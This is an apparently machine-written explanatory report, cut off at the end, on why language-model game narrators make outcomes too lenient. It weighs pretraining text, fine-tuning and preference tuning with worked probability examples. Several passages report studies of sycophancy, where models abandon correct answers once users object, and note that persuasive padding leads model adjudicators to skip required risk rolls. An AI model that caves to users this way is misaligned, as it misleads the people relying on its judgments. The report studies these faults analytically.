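# Why language models soften the consequences of user choices in role-play: pretraining text or preference tuning

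## What a lenient outcome is and which training stages could cause it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also narrate games. A player types what a character does and the model writes what happens next, so the model determines how the player's choices turn out. Players complain that the outcomes are too lenient and that characters never fail or die, according to the release page of *Wayfarer-12B*, a narrator model from the makers of the text-adventure service AI Dungeon. This leniency could come from the human stories in the text a model first learns from. It could also come from the later training that turns a text predictor into an agreeable assistant.

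In an invented example, a player's thief tries to pick the lock on a guarded door, and the model's instructions give the attempt a 30% chance of success. The scene is run 100 times from the same starting point. A fair narrator would let her succeed about 30 times, and chance alone would keep the count between roughly 21 and 39 in 95% of such batches. If the model lets her succeed 70 times, its leniency is 70 minus 30, or 40 percentage points. In general, leniency is how much milder the narrated outcomes are than a reference rate implies, where the reference rate is how often the choice should fail.

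### Four kinds of mildness

Counting opened locks detects only one kind of leniency, granting too many successes. *PAYADOR* (2025), a paper on language models as game masters, describes a bias towards satisfying the player's expectations, even when this changes the narrated world for no good reason. A larger test used *Call of Cthulhu*, a horror role-playing game in which players roll dice for risky actions and the game master, called the Keeper, decides which actions need a roll. In *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on this decision, using scenarios that human Keepers had checked and that covered 16 skills, including lockpicking. The models allowed 9.26% of the actions that needed a roll to go ahead without one, and demanded a needless roll in only 0.08% of the routine cases.

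That error is very lopsided, but two features of the test limit what it shows. Three quarters of the player statements included persuasive padding, such as a bogus argument for why the climb must succeed, and the error rate on plainly worded statements was 3.63%. The task also ends before any dice are rolled, so it shows models skipping a risk, which is slightly different from a narrator acknowledging a 30% chance of success and then letting the player open the door anyway.

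A narrator can be lenient by making injuries too slight. For example, the lock jams, the guard fires a crossbow at close range, and the bolt only grazes the thief's sleeve. The narrator correctly treats the attempt as a failure but makes the consequence too mild.

A narrator can undo a failure altogether, for example by having a previously unmentioned ally walk in with a key after a guard has caught the thief. Such a reversal isn't necessarily lenient, because a narrator may cancel a consequence to protect the plot rather than the player. In one exchange from *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026), the player starts a ship's self-destruct sequence on a 60-second timer and activates the escape pod. The narrator replies that the sequence has halted to await confirmation and that the pod lies dormant. The ship survives, but the player also loses the way out, and nothing in the story causes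 either event. Early rescues may be part of a wider tendency to resolve uncertainty too soon, which *Spoiler Alert* (2026) found in stories by leading models. The paper measures tension by how hard it is to predict a story's ending from each sentence onwards, and these stories had the lowest tension of any collection it tested.

Finally, characters can forgive too easily. The guard hears the thief's apology and lets her go. *RoleFUZZER* (2026) includes a scoring guide that would detect this. It treats a villain as in role if their tone stays threatening, contemptuous or coldly amused, and as partly out of role if they soften at the player's appeals or show real remorse. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) raises the same concern about models used to simulate people in social research, since a "friendly" model may make them unrealistically agreeable or prosocial.

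One kind of mildness can replace another. Suppose a narrator makes the thief fail exactly 70 times in 100, which is the correct rate, but in 60 of those failures the guard shrugs and walks off. The player still faces almost no consequences for a bad idea. This matters in practice because some games don't let the model decide what succeeds. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) describes a text adventure in which program code determines what changes in the world, and the narrating model may embellish a change but never extend it. The paper argues that a persuasive player can negotiate with rules written as text, while rules written as code bind on every turn. Such a design prevents surplus successes, but the guard can still be too lenient unless the code also tracks the guard.

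### Why leniency needs a reference

Whether a narrator is too kind is a matter of taste unless there is a reference rate for comparison. That rate can come from stated odds, as at the thief's door, from the rules of a game, or from what human game masters and authors wrote for comparable scenes. It also has to fit the request. In a bedtime story the guard should probably turn out to be nice, and if a player asks for an adventure without character deaths, the right death rate is zero. A mild outcome is not an error in these cases, but the same outcome would be an error in a survival horror game with stated odds.

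A good reference is hard to get for some of the kinds of leniency above. Chen and colleagues left persuasion and intimidation out of their test because human Keepers rule on them so differently, depending on the character and the pacing of the drama. Success at physical tasks is therefore the easiest to measure, and forgiveness, where much of the suspected leniency may lie, is the hardest. *LLM Social Simulations* points out that human data on social behaviour are also biased, because people in studies tend to present themselves favourably.

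A narrator can also miss the stated odds without being lenient. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%. It answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the odds, it answered only B. *Failure to Mix* (2025) reports the same pattern in other models, which almost never chose an option when its stated probability was below 50% and almost always chose it when the probability was above 50%.

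With this defect, the narrator would be too harsh on a thief with a 30% chance of picking the lock, because she would fail every time. At a 70% chance she would succeed every time, and the extra 30 points could be mistaken for leniency. A fair test therefore needs both locks. If the narrator merely rounds to the likelier outcome, the two errors average to zero, whereas a lenient narrator produces too many successes on average. The test should also vary the words for the outcomes, since most models in *Failure to Mix* favoured the answer "1" over "0" regardless of the odds. Neither experiment involved a story, and a narrator in the middle of a plot might treat odds differently.

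### What each stage of training could teach

Developers build a chat model in stages. The Olmo 3 models from the Allen Institute for AI are a convenient example because the institute has published their data and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights) from every stage.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes using up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Nobody has yet trained the resulting base model to please anyone, and what it has learned about thieves and guards comes from that text. But Olmo 3 then goes through "midtraining" on another 100 billion tokens, into which the team deliberately mixed instructions with their responses. A mild outcome from this base model could therefore come partly from assistant-style text, not only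 from novels.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses. Olmo 3 Instruct, the version for ordinary conversation, trained on responses to about 2.15 million prompts. GPT-4.1 wrote some of these responses, replacing those from older models. The prompts include chat, mathematics, code, safety and science. Interactive fiction has no category of its own, although some may appear among the 302,406 prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations between real users and chatbots, so any lesson about consequences is probably indirect. The examples show requests being fulfilled, and a model could apply that pattern to the thief's attempt to open the lock, because it resembles a request to open the door.

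Preference tuning uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one response in each pair marked as better. Developers can use these pairs to train a reward model, which scores responses, and then train the chat model to produce responses that score well. They can also use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chat model on the pairs without a separate reward model. Both methods shift the model towards the preferred kind of response, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. If the better response tends to be the one in which the door opens, the model becomes more likely to write that outcome.

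Preference tuning can use judgments from models as well as people, although its reward-model version is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The preference data for Olmo 3 Instruct contains roughly 260,000 pairs of responses. In about half of them, neither a person nor a model compared the responses. Instead, a large model, Qwen3 32B, wrote the preferred response, and a much smaller one from the same family, Qwen3 0.6B, wrote the rejected response. GPT-4.1 judged most of the remaining pairs. A question about "what raters like" therefore has to cover models as raters.

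Olmo 3 ends with reinforcement learning, much of it on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. This stage has the least obvious bearing on how a model plays a guard. The order of the stages also varies between models. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the released checkpoints of Apertus 1.5, another open model, which went through reinforcement learning before DPO, and of an Olmo 3 variant that skipped SFT. The same kind of stage can also have effects of different sizes. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how varied in meaning the answers of Olmo 3 checkpoints were. The reasoning version lost 62% of the base model's variety at SFT and a further 4% at DPO, while Instruct lost 38% and 23%. Both versions went through the same kinds of training in the same order, on different data, but Instruct also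 began from the reasoning version's SFT checkpoint, which makes the comparison somewhat harder to interpret. These figures measure variety rather than leniency, but they are a reason to be cautious about blaming DPO or SFT in general.

### Four accounts of the cause

The *pretraining account* holds that the base model is already lenient because people write about successful attempts and surviving heroes more often than the odds warrant. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) provides the underlying reasoning that, without other instructions, a language model's probabilities should follow how often people write about an event, which matches how often it happens only to the extent that writers report events without bias. In fiction, an author may also mention a 30% chance of success so that the hero can beat the odds.

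According to the *preference account*, leniency comes from rewarding pleasant outcomes. A human or model judge prefers the scene in which the thief gets in, and tuning teaches the model the same preference. The makers of AI Dungeon give this explanation. In its most plausible form, the account doesn't require the preference data to include any such scenes. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied a related fault, in which a model caves by abandoning a correct answer once the user objects. In Olmo 3 7B, the rate of caving rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO, although they found no examples of it in the preference data. The larger Qwen model caved 22.5 times as often as the small one. When the larger model's responses were preferred in every pair, the student caved in 35% of cases, compared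 with 0.6% when the labels were reversed.

A chat model can evidently pick up an agreeable habit from the models that write its training pairs, even when no judge selects for agreement. Lenient narration might spread the same way, but that is a guess, since Blank and colleagues tested only factual multiple-choice questions on fairly small models. DPO doesn't always produce the effect. In Tülu 3, whose pairs came from a broad pool of models, the official DPO stage slightly reduced caving.

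According to the *demonstration account*, the model imitates the mild, helpful manner of its SFT examples when it narrates. The best evidence that examples can set a narrator's severity is Wayfarer, which AI Dungeon's developers made harsh by SFT alone, starting from a base model and using simulated adventures in which characters failed often and could die. That doesn't establish that gentle examples made other narrators gentle. Blank and colleagues partly measured the effect of imitation on caving, the fault they studied. SFT on the preferred responses alone raised caving by less than half as much as DPO did.

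On the *amplification account*, tuning makes the base model's more common outcome even more common, whether or not that outcome is lenient. If the base model opens the lock 55 times in 100, the tuned model might open it 90 times, but if the base model opens it 40 times, the tuned model might open it only 10. Jang and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern in OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. On a scale from 0 to 1, the distance between the odds they requested and the answers they got grew from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after the final reinforcement learning.

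Older evidence from whole plots fits amplification only in part. Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, compared film synopses by people with synopses that GPT-4 wrote from the same premises. The most common human plot, a fall followed by a recovery, made up more than half of GPT-4's synopses, as amplification would predict. Two plots that end in ruin fell from 14.6% to 1.3% and from 9.3% to 1.7%, which fits either amplification or a preference for happy endings. But the steady climb from misery to fortune, which was rare among the human plots at 4.4%, roughly tripled to 13.0%, and amplifying the most common plot cannot explain that increase. Tian and colleagues had no base version of GPT-4 to compare, and they mention RLHF only as a possible explanation.

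All four accounts can be partly true of the same model. Suppose the base model opens the 30% lock 45% of the time, the SFT checkpoint 55% and the final model 70%. Pretraining would then contribute 15 of the 40 points above 30%, SFT 10 and preference tuning 15, though some of the later growth could be amplification of the early tilt. This split would show when the leniency appeared, but not where it originated. GPT-4.1, which wrote some of Olmo 3's SFT examples, is itself a tuned model, so any leniency Olmo 3 learned by imitating it may have originated in the rewards used to train GPT-4.1.

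## How preference tuning changes the probabilities of outcomes

Preference tuning makes a model write high-scoring outcomes more often, and under idealised conditions a short formula gives the exact increase. We can therefore calculate, before looking at any real games, how much raters' modest preference for mercy would soften a narrator.

In the usual version, the developer wants the highest average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a starting model. The penalty is a weight, β, times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. That is the average, over the tuned model's own responses, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. A large β keeps the tuned model close to where it began. The best trade-off between reward and penalty has an exact solution:

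tuned probability = starting probability × exp(r/β) ÷ Z

Here r is the reward for a response, exp is the exponential function, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising model output, gives a short derivation and credits the result to the researchers who introduced DPO. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot improve the total, so r − β log(tuned ÷ starting) must be the same for every response. Rearranging this gives the formula.

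*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the same formula as an update of beliefs, with the starting model as the prior and the reward in place of evidence. This is a strange update for a narrator, because a pleasant outcome gains probability as if there were evidence that it happened.

### A worked example

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a base model ends a risky scene harshly 60% of the time and forgivingly 40%. Every forgiving ending receives 1 more unit of reward than every harsh one, and β is 0.5. Since exp(1/0.5) is about 7.4, tuning multiplies the odds of a forgiving ending by 7.4, which raises its probability from 40% to 83%.

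The penalty stops forgiving endings from reaching 100%. If harsh endings get a reward of 0 and forgiving ones get 1, a model that keeps its original probabilities averages 0.40 with no penalty. A model that always forgives averages 1.00, but its penalty is 0.46, which leaves 0.54. At 83% forgiving endings, the reward is 0.83 and the penalty is 0.20, which leaves 0.63, the highest result for any mixture.

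The change looks larger to players because they experience many turns in a row. If turns were independent, the chance of getting through five without a setback would be about 1% with the base model and about 40% with the tuned one. These figures are only a rough guide, because each turn in a real game continues the text before it and so depends on earlier turns.

In this calculation, preference tuning makes the model lenient even if pretraining did not. If the base model opened the thief's 30% lock exactly 30% of the time, the same tuning would raise that rate to 76%.

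The strength of the effect depends on the reward gap divided by β, and a β of 0.5 produces a mild effect. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes 0.001 as a commonly used value. At that β, a reward gap of only 0.1 makes the better response 2.6 × 10^43 times as likely as a rival that was equally probable before tuning. The paper also derives the β at which two responses with different rewards become equally likely. In the example above it is about 2.5, so forgiveness is the more common ending at any lower β. In a small simulation, the paper predicted that the more likely response would change at a β of 0.132 and observed the change between 0.15 and 0.10. Reward scales differ between systems, so a value of β means little without the size of the rewards.

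*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward a single kind of ending to the goal of maximising average reward. If forgiving endings earned even slightly more reward, a model without a KL penalty would maximise its average by writing only those. The penalty counteracts this pressure but doesn't remove it.

The result also depends on the starting probabilities. If the base model forgives only 1% of the time, the example's tuning raises that to just 7%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) examines this kind of case, where a starting model that splits 99 to 1 can outweigh the preferences of a minority of raters. If two endings earn equal rewards, tuning leaves their relative odds unchanged at any β. This is a problem for the amplification account. With an indifferent rater and an ideal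 optimiser, tuning would amplify nothing, so something else has to favour the common outcome.

All of these calculations need two qualifications. First, the starting model in RLHF is usually the SFT checkpoint, not the raw base model, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. If gentle demonstrations during SFT had already raised forgiving endings from 40% to 50%, the same preference tuning would raise them to 88%. Second, practical training methods only approximate the objective behind the formula, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes for several of them. If a run stops early, the share of forgiving endings may remain well below 83%.

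### From raters' choices to a reward gap

Rewards usually come from comparisons, which are typically turned into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. In this model, the reward gap between two responses equals the log-odds that a rater picks one over the other. A gap of 1 means raters choose the forgiving ending 73% of the time. If they choose it only 55% of the time, the gap shrinks to 0.2, but with β at 0.1 the tuned model still writes the forgiving ending 83% of the time. A preference too slight to notice in a handful of comparisons could therefore change a narrator a lot.

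Endings of the same kind vary in quality, so comparing the rewards of two kinds of ending is harder than comparing the rewards of two texts. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a theorem for the general case. The paper studies sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false belief, but the theorem applies to any yes-or-no property of a response, including whether the guard lets the thief go. Preference tuning makes the property more common if and only if responses with it have a higher average value of exp(r/β) than responses without it.

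That average is very sensitive to rare, excellent responses. Suppose forgiving endings always score 1, while 19 in 20 harsh endings score 0 and the other is a superb death scene that scores 4. Forgiving endings have the higher average reward, 1 against 0.2. With a heavy penalty, such as β of 10, they become slightly more common, rising from 40% to 42%. With β of 0.5, the tuned model writes a harsh ending 97% of the time, almost always a superb death scene. The example is extreme, but it shows that tuning can make harsh endings more common even when raters prefer forgiving ones on average.

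A similar complication arises one step earlier, when the reward model learns from the comparisons. Shapira and colleagues consider pairs in which only one response has the property, and show that, under idealised conditions, the average reward gap has the same sign as the average log-odds that raters prefer that response. If raters preferred the forgiving ending 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but preferred the harsh one 99% of the time in the tenth, the average would favour harshness even though the forgiving ending won most comparisons. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that reward models also carry over traits from the models that developers build them on, so some reward gaps may not come from raters.

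Shapira and colleagues also tested whether differences in reward scores predict behaviour. For each factual question where the user stated or implied a wrong answer, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. They then used the reward model to pick the best of N sampled responses, which has an effect similar to tuning. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others.

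This is decent evidence that the sign of the gap predicts the direction of the change, but it only covers factual errors, and the reward models favoured correction on most prompts. If rewards for story endings vary as much from scene to scene, one round of tuning could make a narrator softer in some scenes and harsher in others, and an average over all scenes would hide both changes.

Under the same theory, a developer can return an unwanted property to its starting frequency by subtracting a specific fixed amount from the reward of every response that has it. In the worked example that amount is 1 unit, which cancels the bonus for forgiveness. But the starting model's rate may itself be wrong. If the starting model opened the 30% lock 45% of the time, the developer would have to subtract about 1.32 units to bring successes down to 30%. The method also needs a reliable detector for the property,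 which is easier to build for an opened lock than for an overly forgiving guard.

### A taste for familiar text

The amplification account has to explain why tuning would favour whatever was already common. One possible reason is that raters like familiar text. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) models this typicality bias by adding α × log(base probability) to the reward, where α is the strength of the bias. In the tilting formula, this term combines with the base probability already there to give the base probability raised to the power 1 + α/β, times the usual factor for everything else that raters value.

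The following application to harsh and forgiving endings is this report's own derivation, not Zhang and colleagues'. Suppose α equals β, so the power is 2, and raters have no other preference. Tuning then squares the base probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. In a gentle genre where the base model writes forgiving endings 60% of the time, the squares are 0.36 and 0.16, and the share of forgiving endings rises to 69%. In a grim genre where the base model writes them 40% of the time, their share falls to 31%.

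Preference tuning softens every genre if raters prefer pleasant outcomes, but if they prefer familiar ones, it makes gentle genres gentler and harsh genres harsher. The table also includes the case in which raters have both preferences, with β and α at 0.5 and a bonus of 1 for forgiveness.

| Share of forgiving endings | Gentle genre | Harsh genre |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 40% |
| After tuning, pleasantness only | 92% | 83% |
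| After tuning, familiarity only | 69% | 31% |
| After tuning, both | 94% | 77% |

Pleasantness adds the same amount to the log-odds of forgiveness in every genre, 2 in this example, whereas familiarity doubles the log-odds from the base model. With these numbers, the two effects together soften any genre in which the base model forgives more than about 12% of the time and make harsher genres even harsher.

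A mixture of this kind could explain why both the most common plot and a rare, happy one became more frequent in the film synopses that Tian and colleagues studied, but so could many other causes.

A weakness of the squaring rule is that familiarity acts on individual texts, not on classes of ending. Suppose the forgiving 60% consists of six texts at 10% each, while the harsh 40% is a single stock death scene. Squaring gives 0.01 for each forgiving text, or 0.06 in total, and 0.16 for the death scene, so forgiving endings drop from 60% to 27%. The figures in the table hold only if the base model spreads its probability equally thinly over both kinds of ending, or if raters respond to the familiarity of the outcome rather than the wording.

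Length also matters, because a longer text nearly always has a lower total probability. A term for the whole text would therefore favour the shorter ending, whether it is harsh or forgiving. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by using log probability per token when they estimated α from rating data, so their estimate can't be used directly in the formula for whole responses. Whether tuning amplifies harsh or forgiving scenes in a real narrator therefore depends on how varied and how long the scenes of each kind are, as well as on which kind is more common.

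### Truthful comparisons can also distort the odds

The distortions described so far come from raters' preferences. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, removed that cause by using a judge that doesn't favor pleasant or familiar outcomes. Their test doesn't involve fiction, but it measures the exact probability of every outcome, which story experiments rarely can.

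In their simulation, a robot arm pushes a 4 cm cube towards a goal, past an object that it should not touch. Each push ends in one of 12 events, defined by where the cube finishes, whether anything hit the protected object, and whether the cube dropped. The nine events that involve a contact or a drop count as hazards. The result depends on friction, control delay and a small error in the stated gap, none of which are in the model's input. The researchers ran all 80 combinations of these factors for each layout and push, so they knew how often each event occurs.

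They first trained a small chat model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on the true frequencies. Its hazard probabilities on new layouts were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points. They then trained it further on comparisons. For each comparison, the simulation supplied a real outcome and two candidate descriptions, and the judge always picked the description nearer to what had happened. A Bradley-Terry loss then raised the chosen description's probability relative to the other's.

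This training damaged an accurate model. It raised the total probability of outcomes that none of the 80 combinations produced from 0.8 points to between 33 and 43, depending on the amount of feedback and the run. Adding comparisons did not reduce this probability, which was 33.1 points with 16 comparisons per condition and between 37.8 and 43.1 with 64 to 1,024. Before training, Shi and colleagues had calculated that the optimum of the loss puts 37.9 points on such outcomes, so the model became less accurate by moving toward that optimum.

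A control shows that the comparisons did not cause the problem. The researchers trained the same starting model on the same judgments, but with a loss that accounts for the judge's rule. The resulting model assigned at most 1.4 points of probability to outcomes that never occur, as did a model trained directly on the real outcomes.

Another invented lock shows how a truthful judge can lead to this. The lock opens 70% of the time and sets off an alarm 30% of the time. It never jams quietly, but a quiet jam is a plausible middle case, equally far from both real outcomes. The judge picks whichever description is closer to what happened, so the quiet jam beats opening when the alarm goes off and beats the alarm when the lock opens. Fitting Bradley-Terry scores to all three pairings in equal numbers gives 53% for opening, 30% for the quiet jam and 17% for the alarm. The quiet jam gets 30% even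 though it never happens, because a description can win comparisons by being close to the real outcome, however unlikely it is.

It can also be hard to call the result lenient or harsh. In the invented lock example, total failures rise from 30% to 47%, while the worst failure becomes about half as common.

In the robot experiment, preference training raised the model's hazard estimates. For one push with a true hazard probability of 20.0%, the trained model gave 36.7%. The robot was not supposed to push if the estimate exceeded a safety threshold chosen for the original model. After 64 comparisons per condition, the model wrongly rejected about 13% of the cases, up from 1.7%, and wrongly allowed none. A game narrator with the same bias would be too pessimistic. Preference training can therefore distort outcomes without making them lenient, even when every judgment is truthful.

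Much of the pessimism came from the list of events. Four of the 12 events are physically impossible, because the cube drops below the table top but ends up on the table, and all four count as hazards. They received 17.1 of the 39.0 points of misplaced probability in one main run and 20.6 of 43.1 in the other. When Shi and colleagues removed these events and retrained, about 29 points still moved to events that never occurred. However, the average hazard error was only 0.76 points larger than with the judge-aware loss, and it was smaller in two of the six runs. The evidence for misplaced probability is therefore stronger than the evidence for pessimism, since the effect on hazards depends on which events can receive that probability.

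Five ways of choosing which pairs to compare gave nearly the same amount of misplaced probability, although the size of the hazard error varied. The choice could have mattered more, because *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that the best-fitting scores depend on which pairs the judge sees when preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The effect also appeared on layouts outside the training set. Still, the evidence comes from one small model and one simulated task, with a fixed menu of events, no story and no player whose hopes might sway the judge.

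The experiment also left out the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. Shi and colleagues note that their loss is equivalent to DPO with β set to 1 and a constant in place of the starting model's probabilities. The tilting formula implies that, with a normal starting model and the same β, outcomes that begin with probabilities near zero would mostly stay near zero.

Tuning could then introduce a different error if the base model was already accurate. Suppose the model opens the 30% lock 30% of the time, and a truthful judge compares only "it opens" with "it stays shut". The judge correctly picks "it opens" in 30% of comparisons. Tuning at β of 1 multiplies the judge's odds by the base model's odds, so the lock then opens only 16% of the time. A 70% lock would open 84% of the time. The odds are squared, as they are with a preference for familiarity, but here the cause is that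 tuning counts accurate information twice.

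## How stories and games written by people treat failure

A base model learns from human-written text how risky choices turn out. The pretraining account therefore holds only if people who take risks fare better in this text than they would under the actual odds or the rules of a game. In some of it they do, but people also write tragedies, crime reports and games in which opening the wrong door is fatal.

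### Reasons to expect leniency from human text

The broadest evidence that people's writing leans positive concerns single words. In *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2014) paid native speakers to rate the most common words from 24 collections of text in 10 languages, including books, news, social media, film subtitles and song lyrics. The speakers gave about 5 million ratings of how the words made them feel, from 1 (saddest) to 9 (happiest). In all 24 collections, the median word scored above the neutral 5. Rarer words were nearly as positive as common ones, with the average rating falling by only about 0.1 for every 10,000 places down the frequency ranking.

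A language model could pick up this tilt, and there is a hint that one did. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked models how it would feel to win or lose small sums, on a scale from −50 to +50. The answers of Llama 3.1 405B, a base model, averaged about +41 for winning £5 and −32 for losing it, whereas people's ratings for the two are about equal in size in the same task. Marks and Vollberg suggest that models may inherit the positive skew of language. They treat the base-model result as preliminary because it comes from one model and an early version of their prompts. The result also concerns how good an outcome feels, not how often it happens. When the tuned models in the study had to choose between a gamble and a sure sum, the extra weight on gains largely disappeared.

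Plots probably support the pretraining account better than vocabulary does. A long story needs its main character, so the author keeps her alive through dangers that ought to kill her. Suppose a novel's heroine faces ten dangers, each with a 20% chance of death. If chance decided, only 11% of such heroines would survive all ten. In a novel with a happy ending, she always survives. Even in a tragedy where she dies in the tenth danger, the text contains nine escapes and one death, a death rate of 10%. A model that perfectly imitated such tragedies would therefore kill the player half as often as the 20% odds imply.

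The argument works even if every story ends badly, but it needs long stories. In a two-page horror story with one danger and one death, the death rate is 100%. A role-play session can run for many turns, and a base model may continue it more like a novel than like a two-page story, but this is a guess.

Stories need setbacks, and the most common human plot in the film study by Tian and colleagues is a fall followed by a recovery. A model that learned to imitate such plots from novels would often let the lock jam or the guard catch the thief, and would then have her escape. The pretraining account therefore explains slight injuries and convenient rescues better than it explains why characters succeed too often at tasks such as picking locks.

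### Texts in which things go badly

Dodds and colleagues warn that a positive vocabulary doesn't make every text positive. They tracked the average happiness of words through three novels. It rises at the end of *The Count of Monte Cristo* but is low at the end of *Moby Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. Words such as "missing", "shot" and "die" are more common in the last tenth of *Moby Dick* than in its first quarter.

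Word ratings are a poor guide to outcomes. The news collections passed the same test of positivity as the song lyrics, even though news is full of crashes, crimes and lost elections. A report of a failed rescue can contain the words "hope", "family" and "rescue". The relevant measure for a narrator is how often people's attempts succeed in the text, which can't be worked out from a list of words.

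Studies of whole plots come closer. *A Survey on Sentiment and Emotion Analysis for Computational Literary Studies* (2018) reviews work by Andrew Reagan and colleagues, who scored the happiness of the language through 1,327 popular books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. Six shapes dominated, and three different ways of grouping the curves agreed on them, according to *Three Stage Narrative Analysis; Plot-Sentiment Breakdown, Structure Learning and Concept Detection* (2025). Three of the shapes end on a rise:

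- Rags to riches (a steady rise)
- Man in a hole (fall, then rise)
- Cinderella (rise, fall, rise)

The other three end on a fall:

- Tragedy (a steady fall)
- Icarus (rise, then fall)
- Oedipus (fall, rise, fall)

The three most downloaded kinds of story in the survey were Icarus, Oedipus and Man in a hole, and the first two end badly. Downloads don't show how much of each kind is in a model's training data, and a curve of happy words only roughly tracks what happens to the hero. Still, these books are evidence that human stories don't always reward the protagonist.

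Where a story appears also makes a large difference. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a classifier to label the main emotion of each sentence in human fiction from three sources. The label was conflict, surprise or curiosity for about 41% of sentences in short stories from *The New Yorker*, compared with 26.5% in stories that recruited writers produced from prompts and 23.2% on StoryStar, a site where anyone can publish. Conflict isn't the same as failure, but a model that imitated StoryStar would narrate noticeably less trouble than one that imitated *The New Yorker*. The web probably holds far more fiction like StoryStar's, which would slightly support the pretraining explanation.

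Unlike adventure novels, crime news over-represents failure. A burglar whom the police catch at the door may appear in the local paper, while one who gets away with a few coins often doesn't. A model that based a thief's chances on crime reports might therefore be much too harsh. Much of a model's training text isn't narrative, and *The Storyteller in the Model* (2026) raises the possibility that expository and technical writing shapes models' behaviour more than storytelling does. For instance, a model could learn from a lock manual which picks work, but not whether guards forgive thieves.

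### Games that kill the player

Text adventures are the human writing closest to what an AI narrator does, since the player types an action and the text describes the result. Their writers decide the consequences in advance. *TextWorld* (Côté, Kádár and colleagues, 2018), a paper on training software agents to play such games, mentions that some commands have random results. For example, going up might succeed 75% of the time and otherwise end in a fall to the previous room. These preset odds provide a failure rate to compare with an AI narrator's.

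Players and writers of interactive fiction have their own terms for how harsh a game is. Andrew Plotkin (1996), a designer of text adventures, proposed five ratings in posts to an online forum. They are now known as the Cruelty Scale, though some prefer "Forgiveness Scale". The ratings depend on whether a mistake can ruin the game and how soon the player finds out. IFWiki's *Category:Works by cruelty scale* lists 1,302 rated works.

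| Rating | What can happen to the player | Works on IFWiki |
|---|---|---|
| Merciful | She can never get stuck | 594 |
| Polite | She can die or get stuck, but knows it at once | 410 |
| Tough | She can get stuck, but sees beforehand that the step is irreversible | 106 |
| Nasty | She can get stuck, and realises only after the step | 64 |
| Cruel | She can get stuck and not realise it even afterwards | 128 |

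Merciful games are the largest group on the wiki's list, at 46%. In the other 54%, rated from Polite to Cruel, the player can die or lose the chance to win. Merciful and Polite games together make up 77%. The list isn't a random sample of interactive fiction, so these shares show only that every grade of harshness is well established.

Plotkin stressed that the scale concerns how much saving and undoing a player needs to do, not difficulty. It doesn't measure how often the player dies either. A Polite game could kill the thief every third turn if she could take back the fatal move each time. *The Zarfian Cruelty Scale, Revisited* (Plotkin, 2019) describes the scale as a division of responsibility between players and authors. If players must save before doing anything dangerous, authors are free to include dangers that wreck the game. Players can explore elsewhere without constantly saving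 when authors must mark the dangers clearly.

Merciful games also tend to protect players by blocking dangerous actions rather than softening their consequences. In an example from IFWiki's *Cruelty scale*, the game doesn't let the player press a button labelled "Inorganic Vaporizer Ray". Players typically complain that an AI narrator lets them take such an action and then nothing much happens. A model that copied games of this kind would block dangerous actions more often, which isn't what players describe.

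A model would learn something closer to leniency from other conventions. Plotkin notes that *Adventure* and *Zork*, two of the earliest text adventures, could bring a dead player back to life but deducted points for it. Players of early games complained about "learning by death", for example when one of two identical doors led to a fatal drop and they could find out which only by trial and error. Later authors responded with retry buttons and with plots in which time loops back after a failure. The *Choose Your Own Adventure* books mostly ended in death or victory, but stories from the publisher Choice of Games have no defeats, because every choice moves the plot forward and every ending is meant to satisfy.

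Training text may not reflect how often players fail, because people don't record every session of a game. A walkthrough, the usual guide to a hard adventure game, lists the commands that lead to victory and leaves out most of the deaths it took to find them. A model could therefore be trained on a good deal of text about a Cruel game that mainly describes success. Reviews and full transcripts would correct this to some extent. The case for or against the pretraining account depends partly on how much of each kind of text a typical training set contains, which is an open question.

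### Film plots by people and by GPT-4

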